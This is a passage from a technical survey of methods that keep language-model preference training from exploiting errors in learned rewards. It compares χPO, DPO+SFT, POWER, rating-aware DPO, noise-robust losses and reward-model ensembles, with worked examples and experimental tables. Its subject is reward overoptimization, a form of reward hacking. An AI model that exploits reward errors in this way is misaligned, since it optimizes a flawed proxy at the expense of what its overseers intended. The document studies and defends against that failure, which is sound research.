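
The second prompt also shows DPO lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data, as several groups have seen in practice. With a small β, that probability shifts to a rare answer that no labeller saw. χPO in the same range of β makes the safe answer more likely.

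This is a worst case that depends on extremely rare answers and an unlucky choice between two reward functions. When policies stay near the reference, the choice of penalty matters less. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which proves guarantees for a related method, notes that the gap between KL and chi-squared divergence is well controlled in that case.

### The summarization experiment

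Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with pairs of summaries ranked by people. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, already fine-tuned to summarize, on 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o then judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of posts on which the model's summary won, with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

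| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With the standard DPO settings, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO did about equally well. χPO did better when training ran longer or the penalty was weaker. A developer who tunes DPO well and stops in time would gain little from switching, but a poor choice of β or training length hurts χPO much less. χPO did not eliminate overoptimization, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

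For the same β, the χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger overall penalty, and the experiment tried only two values of β. However, DPO's best result in the table was no better than χPO's, so DPO with a stronger KL penalty would have to do better than it did at β = 0.05 to change the comparison.

The experiment also used a slightly different algorithm from the one in the theorem. Density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used a clipped version of the link function w^a + γ log w, and searched over a = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. DPO had no equivalent parameters to tune. The paper's table of settings lists values of 1.25 and 2, which appear to be 1 + a. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used a full chi-squared penalty, and every other χPO result used a penalty of order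 1.25, between KL and chi-squared.

By the condition in the previous section, the weaker penalty, at order 1.25, limits the average of a Pareto error only if the tail index is above 5, which excludes case (b) as well as case (c). Huang and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for these weaker penalties, with slower improvement as data grow, but they do not write out the proof.

### Preferences that no single score explains

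The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent a group that on the whole prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Without such scores, there may be no best answer. A common substitute is the minimax winner, a policy (possibly a random mixture of answers) that no rival beats more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough. They construct two problems with the same reference policy but different preferences. In both, some minimax winner has density ratios of at most 2, so the data cover it well, and the algorithm is given two preference models, one of which is correct. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, in at least one of the problems some other policy beats the learned policy at least 53 per cent of the time on average.

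General preferences are difficult to handle because a winner has to hold up against every rival, including those absent from the data. Comparing two answers with a common third one is enough to rank them under Bradley–Terry scores, but not under general preferences.

An iterative version of χPO, which trains the policy against its own earlier versions, does have a guarantee here, but under a stronger condition. For every policy, the reference must cover some reply that does nearly as well against it as any other. The main theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a single score explains people's choices.

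### What "provably robust" covers

Huang and colleagues describe χPO as "provably robust to overoptimization" in their ICLR 2025 abstract. In the theorem, the true reward is whatever reward explains the labels, so the loss that shrinks as n grows is measured in that reward. If labellers consistently prefer answers that only look correct, the theorem guarantees that χPO will do well at producing answers that look correct.

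More data can make this worse, because the penalty the theorem prescribes weakens as the dataset grows. Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed answer 1 per cent of the time, and labellers' choices imply a reward 1 point above every alternative. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the mixed penalty gives the flawed answer 9 per cent of the time. With 100 times as many comparisons, a β proportional to 1/√n falls to 0.01, and the flawed answer's share rises to 93 per cent. Keeping β at 0.1 would hold the share at 9 per cent, but the theorem's β·C term would then not shrink with more data. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does cover misspecification, if the proxy's correlation with the true reward is known.

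Random mistakes by labellers are a milder problem. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random, the better answer of each pair still wins more often, so the order of the rewards is preserved but their sizes are distorted. The Bradley–Terry assumption still fails, so Theorem 3.1 no longer applies as stated. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that noisy or flipped labels can distort policies trained with DPO, so practitioners tend to use it on carefully cleaned data. *SquareχPO* (2025) modifies χPO to add robustness and privacy protection.

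Theorem 3.1 does not cover unbounded errors because it requires both R_max and V_max to be finite. If the errors of case (b) are part of the reward that explains the labels, clipping them at 100 still leaves R_max at about 100 and the factor e^(2R) at about 10^87. If the large errors appear only in the learned reward and the true reward stays between 0 and 1, the bound is far better, because it grows only as a power of V_max. The chi-squared limit on average error in case (b) holds either way, since it follows from the finite variance of the error and does not depend on the theorem.

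The assumption that fails most visibly in practice is that the reference model wrote the answers in the preference data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, includes answers from GPT-4 and other models. The developer can't compute the probability that GPT-4 gave to an answer, so the ratio in χPO compares the policy with a model that did not produce the data. A small ratio therefore doesn't mean that the data cover the answer well. Barla and colleagues propose an ensemble method that does not need those probabilities, but they prove its guarantee only for finite sets of prompts and answers with no generalization between them.

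Other theoretical work qualifies the claim that KL regularization is too weak. Huang and colleagues measure success by true reward alone. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that if success is instead true reward minus a KL penalty, single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for learning in one-step choice problems. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for the forward KL divergence in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. This divergence averages log(1/w) under the reference policy, so it penalizes neglecting the reference policy's outputs more than it penalizes large ratios. To get within ε of the best penalized score, their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Theorem 3.1, but this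 advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also proves a guarantee relative to the best covered policy, using a weighted entropy instead of chi-squared divergence, so single-policy guarantees are not unique to χPO.

The evidence from larger models is mostly about DPO's weakness. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), DPO with β = 0.05 worked for most of the models trained, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2. DPO can therefore remain sensitive to β at a scale 70 times that of the TL;DR experiment. The researchers did not try χPO, so we don't know whether it would have avoided the collapse, and repetitive text may have causes other than errors in the learned reward.

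## Other preference-optimization methods with robustness proofs

Several other methods have proofs like χPO's. Most deal with coverage error, and a few with labels that are wrong at random. Every theorem below that limits the loss of true reward assumes that the true and learned rewards are bounded, which rules out cases (b) and (c) unless something caps the errors. The methods differ mainly in which policies the data must cover and in how closely the training loss matches the objective in the proof.

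### How a worst-case reward becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a contest between a policy and a reward function. (They are a different group from Liu, Sun and Zheng, who proposed the max-min method for correlated proxies.) The policy π maximizes the following quantity, and the reward function r then minimizes it:

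η · [ average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy − β · KL ] + misfit(r).

The misfit is the DPO-style loss of r on the recorded comparisons. A reward function that gives a low score to an answer labellers clearly preferred has a large misfit, so the worst-case reward function mostly lowers the scores of answers about which the data contain little information. The baseline is included because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

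Solving this directly would mean finding a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, choosing the reward first and then the best policy for it:

1. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a fixed r satisfies r = β log w + β log Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. That policy's average reward minus the KL penalty is therefore β log Z.
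3. Substituting both into the bracket cancels log Z and leaves −β times the average of log w under the baseline.
4. Since log w = log π − log π₀ and π₀ is fixed, training can only change the −β log π part.

This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's answers. With the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline, the method minimizes

DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log π(y⁺)).

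They call it regularized preference optimization (RPO), and other papers call it DPO+SFT. Cen et al. and Fisch et al. proposed variants of the same objective in 2024, according to Huang et al.

Suppose, for example, that three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and that the first is preferred to the second in the only comparison. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the second answer zero probability, however it divides the rest between the first and the third. It may therefore give the worthless third answer half the time. Adding the supervised term prevents this by putting all the probability on the first answer.

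Theorem 5.3 says that, with high probability and up to constants,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √L + KL(π*, π₀) ] / √n,

where R is the largest possible reward and L measures the size of the class of reward functions. C compares the error in the average reward of π* with the typical error on the labelled pairs. Only the policy π* needs good coverage, as in χPO's theorem, but here C depends on the labelled data, whoever wrote the answers.

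This pessimism is very strong when the class of rewards is flexible enough. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and R, an answer that appears in no comparison gets reward 0, and its density ratio can't exceed 1. In case (a), 60,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have about an 89 per cent chance of missing the harmful event. If they miss it, its probability can't rise above one in a million. But with such a class, the method learns nothing about good answers outside the data. A practical reward model has to generalize, which weakens this protection.

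The measured gains over DPO were small. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with η = 0.005. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56 per cent of the time for one and 54 per cent for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from a tie. RPO also gave the preferred answers a higher probability than DPO did, but its supervised term directly rewards this.

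### The counterexample without convexity

Theorem 5.3 applies to the original contest, in which the reward function is chosen in response to the policy. It also applies to the supervised loss if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition.) Linear reward models form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.

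Huang and colleagues show in Appendix A.1 that the supervised loss can fail without convexity. They reuse the two-prompt problem on which DPO fails, with the same two possible reward functions, which differ only in which of two rare answers is good. When neither rare answer appears in the data, the two functions have the same supervised loss and the same misfit, because swapping the rare answers turns one function into the other. No weight on the supervised term can distinguish them, and in the worst case training picks the wrong one.

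With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, the policy gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time on the second prompt. A larger β leaves the same slowly shrinking loss as in DPO.

The failure disappears if the class also contains the average of the two reward functions. The average assigns 0.5 to both rare answers, the same as the safe answer, so a policy has less to gain by moving towards either of them. That makes β log Z smaller, so the minimization selects the average. The best policy for this reward gives the safe answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The failure comes entirely from reversing the order, because the original contest avoids it even without the average. In that contest, the reward function selected would always be the one that makes the policy's preferred rare answer worthless.

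The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for the supervised loss, but it uses a class of only two functions, which is very different from the class a large neural network can represent. Given two networks, a single network about twice as wide can compute their average, so the class for a large model may be closer to convex than this example suggests.

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Paria Rashidinejad and Yuandong Tian give a partial reply to Huang and colleagues' argument about DPO. They object that the argument requires training to change parameters for answers with no samples, which gradient-based training would not do. The objection holds if every answer has its own parameter, because the parameters for both rare answers would then keep their initial values. It is weaker for language models, whose answers share parameters, so training on one answer changes the probabilities of others.

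### Answers that labellers seldom compared

Rashidinejad and Tian give their own counterexample, in which the rare answer does have a sample. There are three answers with rewards between 0 and 1. Almost all comparisons involve the good answer, and a single one involves a poor answer. If the poor answer wins that comparison, DPO, two of its variants (IPO and SimPO) and χPO with β up to 1/3 all lose more than 0.15 in true reward. This happens with a probability of at least 10 per cent, which matches a 37 per cent chance of exactly one such comparison multiplied by a 27 per cent chance that an answer worth 1 point less wins it.

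This doesn't contradict χPO's theorem, which assumes that the reference policy generated the dataset's answers. Here the starting policy gives all three answers equally often, but they don't appear equally often in the dataset.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a good answer loses its only comparison and training makes a good starting model worse. They prove that DPO+SFT and the other four methods all fail this way.

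Their first remedy, POWER, uses the same adversarial game as Liu and colleagues but replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy, which favours policies that spread their probability widely. Weighting each answer by 1/length gives a loss that doesn't include the reference policy and has three main parts: a DPO-style comparison of log-probabilities per token, a small margin that depends on the two lengths, and a supervised term.

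The theorem replaces KL(π*, π₀) with log(longest answer length × vocabulary size). This is about 19 for answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, while a good policy could easily be 100 nats from the reference. POWER can therefore learn more from well-covered answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Its proof again applies to the original contest, and the training loss is equivalent to that contest only under regularity conditions on the rewards. Without these conditions, POWER produces the same tie in the two-reward example if all the answers have equal length.

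POWER prevents the first failure in the paper's example but not the second, which dynamic labels are added to address. Each recorded label starts at 1 and drifts towards the value at which its gradient would vanish. The model learns the preference for a common pair before the label has moved far, but for a rare pair the label moves first and the model stays close to where it started. Theorem 2 proves both effects, but it gives each answer its own parameter, treats each pair separately and leaves out the supervised term.

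They tested the combination, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The table gives length-controlled win rates (in per cent) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. "Own samples" means the starting model generated the answers in the preference data.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing data | HelpSteer2, own samples | UltraFeedback, existing data | UltraFeedback, own samples |
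|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

χPO's results fit its assumption well. It was 7 to 9 points behind DPO on existing data but level or slightly ahead when the starting model wrote the answers. The starting models also differed between the two kinds of run, so the source of the data may not be the only cause. DPO+SFT was behind DPO in three of the four settings.

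POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every column, but the properties proved for it may not be the reason. SimPO also divides log-probabilities by length and has no reference policy. It fails in the three-answer example, yet it came within a point of POWER in two settings, so length normalization could account for much of POWER's advantage over DPO.

Barla and colleagues' ensemble method also allows for data from an unknown source. It splits the comparisons into equal parts, trains a pessimistic version of DPO on each, and uses rejection sampling to draw answers from a cautious combination of the resulting models.

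### What ratings add

A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. Luca Viano, Ruida Zhou and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a rating gap g, an estimate of how much better the preferred answer is. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 supplies the ratings. Their first method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the gap inside the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log w(y⁺) − β log w(y⁻) − (β/β₁) · g ).

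The larger the rating gap, the further apart training pushes the two answers. A small β₁ puts more trust in the ratings.

Theorem 4.3 limits the loss to a constant times

√( C_max · min(E_DPO, E_rating) ).

E_DPO is the squared error from learning on comparisons alone, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. E_rating is the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Accurate ratings can therefore replace many comparisons, and bad ratings do not worsen the bound if β₁ is set to β · E_rating/E_DPO. Developers would have to estimate this value.

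Unusually, this bound tolerates heavy tails in the ratings. If each rating has an independent error from case (b), the gap between two ratings has an error variance of 1.5, so E_rating is 1.5 however many ratings there are. In case (c), E_rating is infinite, so the correct weight on the ratings is zero and the bound is the same as DPO's. But a developer who estimated E_rating from a modest sample would miss the rarest errors and give the ratings too much weight.

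The second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared-error term that fits the implicit reward gap to the rating gap. It assumes that rating errors are Gaussian with mean zero and variance V. Its bound replaces a factor of e^R · R² with R² + V when R² + V is smaller. If R = 5 and V = 1, the two factors are about 3,700 and 26, so ratings reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 140. If R = 1 and V = 1, they are about 2.7 and 2, so ratings hardly help. Most of the benefit comes from large reward differences, which comparisons measure poorly.

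Both theorems include C_max, the largest coverage coefficient of any candidate policy. Ratings make the learned reward more accurate on the data, but a coefficient 10,000 times larger cancels a hundredfold reduction in error. As with DPO, the KL penalty can't rule out policies with such large coefficients, so the proof requires data that cover all of them.

If the reference policy generated the answers, adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty gives a stronger theorem, in which the best policy's coefficient replaces C_max. But Viano and colleagues found that this term can make training numerically unstable.

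The wide coverage condition may also be stricter than necessary. Both theorems measure success by true reward minus a KL penalty, and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* reports that covering one good policy can be enough by that measure. RDPO has no pessimism apart from its KL penalty, so a more pessimistic algorithm might need less coverage.

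In the main experiments, RDPO had the best win rate in three of six combinations of model and benchmark. Another experiment swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in 10 or 30 per cent of the training data. Performance fell quickly with β₁ = 1/40 but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10, which gives the ratings less weight. The swaps were random, so they did not test mistakes that the ratings and the labels share, which would affect both parts of the loss in the same direction.

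### Flipped labels

Another group of methods assumes that some labels are simply wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which assumes that each label has a known probability ε of being flipped. It replaces the DPO loss on each pair with

[ (1 − ε) · loss(as labelled) − ε · loss(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. If A is the loss with the correct label and B is the loss with the wrong one, the average is [ (1 − ε)((1 − ε)A − εB) + ε((1 − ε)B − εA) ] / (1 − 2ε). The terms in B cancel, leaving A. But the correction amplifies chance variation. At ε = 0.4, for example, the two losses have weights of 3 and −2.

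The correction can also make overoptimization worse when each pair appears only once, as is typical for language models. If a policy's implicit reward already puts the preferred answer 5 points ahead, the ordinary DPO loss has a gradient of only 0.007 with respect to that gap. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss has a gradient of 0.34, about 50 times larger. This gradient stays above a third however large the gap becomes, so the gap keeps growing unless a separate limit is placed on the reward or the policy.

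*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows different flip rates for the two labels. The paper shows that such noise is equivalent to a single average rate because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. For example, if half the pairs have a flip rate of 30 per cent and the other half have 10 per cent, the equivalent rate is 20 per cent.

The paper then uses symmetric losses, for which the loss on a pair and the loss on its reversal add up to a constant K. With flip rate ε, the average loss is (1 − 2ε) · loss(correct) + εK, which is minimized at the same point as the clean loss for any ε below one half. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the flip rate. The DPO loss isn't symmetric, because the sum of the two losses grows as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens.

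*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that methods that assume a particular noise model may be unrealistic. The usual alternative is distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst data distribution near the observed one. The paper argues that standard versions are too conservative and often hard to solve, and proposes a lighter method with a guarantee that covers errors in the preference signal.

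*PORT* (2026) reweights individual tokens instead of whole answers. In its experiments, as the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, DPO's score fell from 0.45 to 0.38 and PORT's lead over the best method that weights whole answers grew from 0.03 to 0.06. The paper's proof covers the bias of the gradient, not the reward of the trained policy, and holds only when human labels are less certain than the model's implicit preferences.

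A flipped label is a mild error because it has no magnitude. An answer overrated by 100 points and one overrated by 10,000 both win nearly every comparison, so comparisons alone can't show how heavy the tail is. Corrections for random flips also don't help with systematic mistakes. If labellers choose a convincing wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, a correction for 20 per cent random flips treats that answer as the true favourite and trains the model more strongly towards it.

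### The assumptions side by side

For the flipped-label methods, the table covers only the two identities derived above, which concern the loss, not the trained policy's reward.

| Method | Error covered | Coverage needed | Bounded rewards? | Does the proof cover the practical algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Too few comparisons | One good policy, with answers from the reference policy | Yes | Partly: most experiments used a weaker penalty |
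| DPO+SFT | Too few comparisons | One good policy | Yes | Only if the reward class is convex or nearly so |
| POWER | Too few comparisons | One good policy | Yes | Only under conditions on the reward class |
| Dynamic labels | Chance results on rarely compared pairs | None: rare pairs stay near the starting model | No | No: simplified updates, without the supervised term |
| RDPO, KL | Too few comparisons, inaccurate ratings | Every candidate policy | Yes | Mostly: the proof also restricts the policies |
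| ML-RDPO, KL | Too few comparisons, Gaussian rating noise | Every candidate policy | Yes | Mostly: the proof also restricts the policies |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO, KL plus chi-squared | As above | One good policy, with answers from the reference policy | Yes | No: the main experiments used KL alone |
| Robust DPO | Random flips at a known rate | None, but only labelled pairs benefit | No | Yes, for the loss |
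| Symmetric losses | Random flips at an unknown rate below one half | None, but only labelled pairs benefit | No | Yes, for the loss |

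## Penalties for uncertainty about the reward

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward where the reward model's score is uncertain, so the policy can move freely wherever the reward model is reliable. A divergence penalty also limits useful rare skills, because it penalizes departures from the reference policy even where the reward model is accurate.

The methods below estimate uncertainty about the reward more directly than χPO, which uses the density ratio as a stand-in for it. They usually train several reward models and measure how much the models' scores differ. This works well against heavy-tailed errors when the models make their large errors on different outputs, but fails when they all make the same large error.

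### Lowering a doubtful score

An ensemble is a set of k reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine their scores r₁, …, r_k for an output:

- the mean score
- the lowest score, min(r₁, …, r_k)
- mean − λ · variance, where the variance is the average of (rᵢ − mean)².

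Suppose four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 1.2, so a policy trained on the mean still gains from the answer. The lowest score is −2. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which gives 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = −0.08 when λ = 0.5. A single model that overrates an answer can raise the mean, but the lowest score is too high only if all five models overrate it.

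The models need a common zero point for this to work. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 3 points below the others. That model would then always give the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small loss that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero.

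Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO) needs only one reward model. It comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. (They are a different group from Zhang, Li and colleagues, who studied Rényi penalties.) The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, r(y) = φ·e(y), where e(y) is a list of numbers describing the output and φ is the list of weights. The preference data determine some weights well and others poorly. AdvPO considers every φ in the confidence region

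(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b².

Here φ̂ is the fitted weights, b sets the size of the region, and M is the sum of e(y)e(y)ᵀ over the training answers, plus a small constant matrix. The region is narrow for combinations of features that are common in the training data. The policy then maximizes its reward under the worst φ in the region, relative to a set of acceptable reference answers and minus a KL penalty. This worst case has a closed form:

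estimated gain over the reference answers − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ),

where g is the policy's average features minus those of the reference answers.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each answer because the same φ has to apply to all of the policy's answers. Suppose the weight on one feature could be wrong by 2 in either direction. Half of the policy's answers have a value of +1 for this feature, the other half have −1, and the reference answers average 0. A penalty on each answer would subtract 2 from every answer's reward. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because any change in the weight that lowers the reward for one half raises it for the other half by the same amount.

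### A distribution over rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from one formula. They replace an output's score with a distribution p over its possible rewards. An adversary may swap p for a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The result is an effective reward to use in place of the score:

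effective reward = min over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p) ] = −β log( average under p of exp(−r/β) ).

The worst Q multiplies the probability of each reward r by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β), which favours low rewards. A very large β keeps Q close to p, so the effective reward is close to the mean. It falls to the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If p is a normal distribution, the effective reward is exactly mean − variance/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

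Pessimism is optional here, because the same paper also uses a Bayesian argument with no adversary to derive an optimistic formula, +β log(average of exp(r/β)), in which uncertainty about the reward raises the effective reward.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient from training as β, so that λ needs no tuning. They recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, but it can be far too pessimistic when β is small. In the example with four scores of 2 and one of −2, the exact effective reward at β = 0.1 is −1.84. The variance formula, with their estimate of the variance, gives −14.8, which is far below the lowest score, a possibility they acknowledge. The KL coefficient of 0.01 in Coste and colleagues' experiments would give λ = 50, but those experiments used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients can differ, and tuning them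 separately looks safer until someone tests the default in training.

Heavy tails can also make the exact formula fail. If the true reward is the score minus an error from case (c), very low true rewards are too likely for the average of exp(−r/β) to be finite. The effective reward is then minus infinity for every output, so it can't rank them. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk, the average reward over a chosen share of the worst possibilities. For a score s with a case (c) error, the worst 5 per cent of possible true rewards average about s − 22, which is finite and usable.

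### The first experiment and cheaper ensembles

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. The proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different seeds. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, Coste and colleagues also ran experiments with 25 per cent of the labels flipped.

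With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. True reward didn't fall when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty, but with noisy labels it did fall when the ensemble used the mean score. A fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

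The results for PPO were weaker. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without visibly reducing performance. Preventing it with a KL penalty alone required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The gold model is correct by definition, as in Gao and colleagues' study, so these experiments cover limited data and random label noise but not systematic labeling errors.

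Running five reward models takes a lot of computation, so later methods share most of the parameters. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained model and trains only small added matrices. Their five-member ensemble trained 1.25 per cent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Plain LoRA members were too similar to give a useful measure of uncertainty, so the researchers added a training term that pushes the members' matrices apart. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.5 per cent with full fine-tuning, 71 per cent with a plain LoRA ensemble and 72 per cent with the diverse version.

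In Zhai and colleagues' summarization task, optimizing the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to overoptimization. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean, alongside a KL penalty, removed the overoptimization. They warn that the uncertainty penalty can discourage good answers that differ only slightly from the training data.

Training several linear heads on one shared model takes even less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the lowest score from three heads worked about as well as the lowest from three separate models. According to a review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), other evidence favours LoRA over linear heads.

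AdvPO's summaries beat ordinary PPO's 75 per cent of the time and lost 18 per cent in tests that combined human and GPT-4 judgments. Part of this advantage came from the reference answers. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 per cent wins and 39 per cent losses. On a dialogue dataset with reference answers of mixed quality, AdvPO won 31 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO, lost 20 per cent and tied the rest.

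The choice of method may matter less than these papers imply. *RewardUQ* (2026), a broader comparison of common ensembles and Bayesian methods, tests accuracy and calibration and finds that the reward model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier work started from general pretrained models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict rewards. However, ensemble members that share a tuned starting point may inherit the same mistakes, which tests on labelled comparisons could easily miss.

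### How independent errors thin the tail

The papers above don't work out what an ensemble does to a power-law tail, but the derivation is short. Suppose two reward models have independent errors from case (c), so each error exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5). The lower of the two scores is the true reward plus the smaller error, which exceeds x only if both errors do:

P(smaller error > x) = x^(−1.5) · x^(−1.5) = x^(−3).

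This is the same error as in case (b). Its variance is finite, so a chi-squared budget of 0.1 limits the rise in average error to 0.27. The same budget sets no limit when either model is used alone.

The combining rule matters a great deal. The next table applies each rule to five models with independent case (c) errors.

| Rule | What a very large combined error requires | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
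| Mean | One model with a large error | 1.5 |
| Median | Three models | 4.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | Three models | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | All five models | 7.5 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | All five models, with nearly equal errors | 9.5 |

Each model that has to be wrong adds 1.5 to the index. The variance rule adds another 2 because, for a combined error of size x, the five errors can differ only by about √x. The mean does much worse because a single error of 5x is enough to make the average x. Averaging five models instead of using one therefore only about halves the probability of a very large error and leaves the index at 1.5.

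No finite ensemble makes a heavy tail light, however. If P is one model's probability of an error above x, the lowest of k independent scores has an error above x with probability P^k, and

exp(tx) · P^k = ( exp(tx/k) · P )^k.

The right-hand side goes to infinity for every positive t when P is heavy-tailed, so the combined error is also heavy-tailed. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues therefore still applies, and a KL budget doesn't limit the average error. Yet Coste and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and AdvPO all combine their uncertainty penalties with KL. Barla and colleagues do the same, with an objective that uses the lowest reward implied by several DPO models. For independent power-law errors, a chi-squared penalty would be a better choice than KL.

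If errors can also be large and negative, taking the lowest score from five reward models makes a severe underestimate about five times as likely as using one model, because any one of the five can cause it. The policy can't exploit an underestimate, but it may never learn a good answer that one model scores far too low.

### Errors that every model shares

The calculation above assumes the models' errors are independent, but models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. Each model's error can be written as a shared part plus an individual part. The lowest score contains all of the shared part, however many models there are. The shared part also has no effect on the variance, because subtracting the mean from each score cancels it.

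Even a small shared part restores the original tail. Suppose one large case (c) error in every 100 is common to both models. The probability that both errors exceed x is then about

0.01 · x^(−1.5) + x^(−3).

The shared term is the larger one for errors above about 22. An error above 10,000 has probability 10^−8, compared with 10^−12 if all errors were independent. The tail index is 1.5 again, so a chi-squared budget no longer limits the average error. The total damage is therefore unbounded, although the ensemble still reduces the damage possible at any given error size about tenfold.

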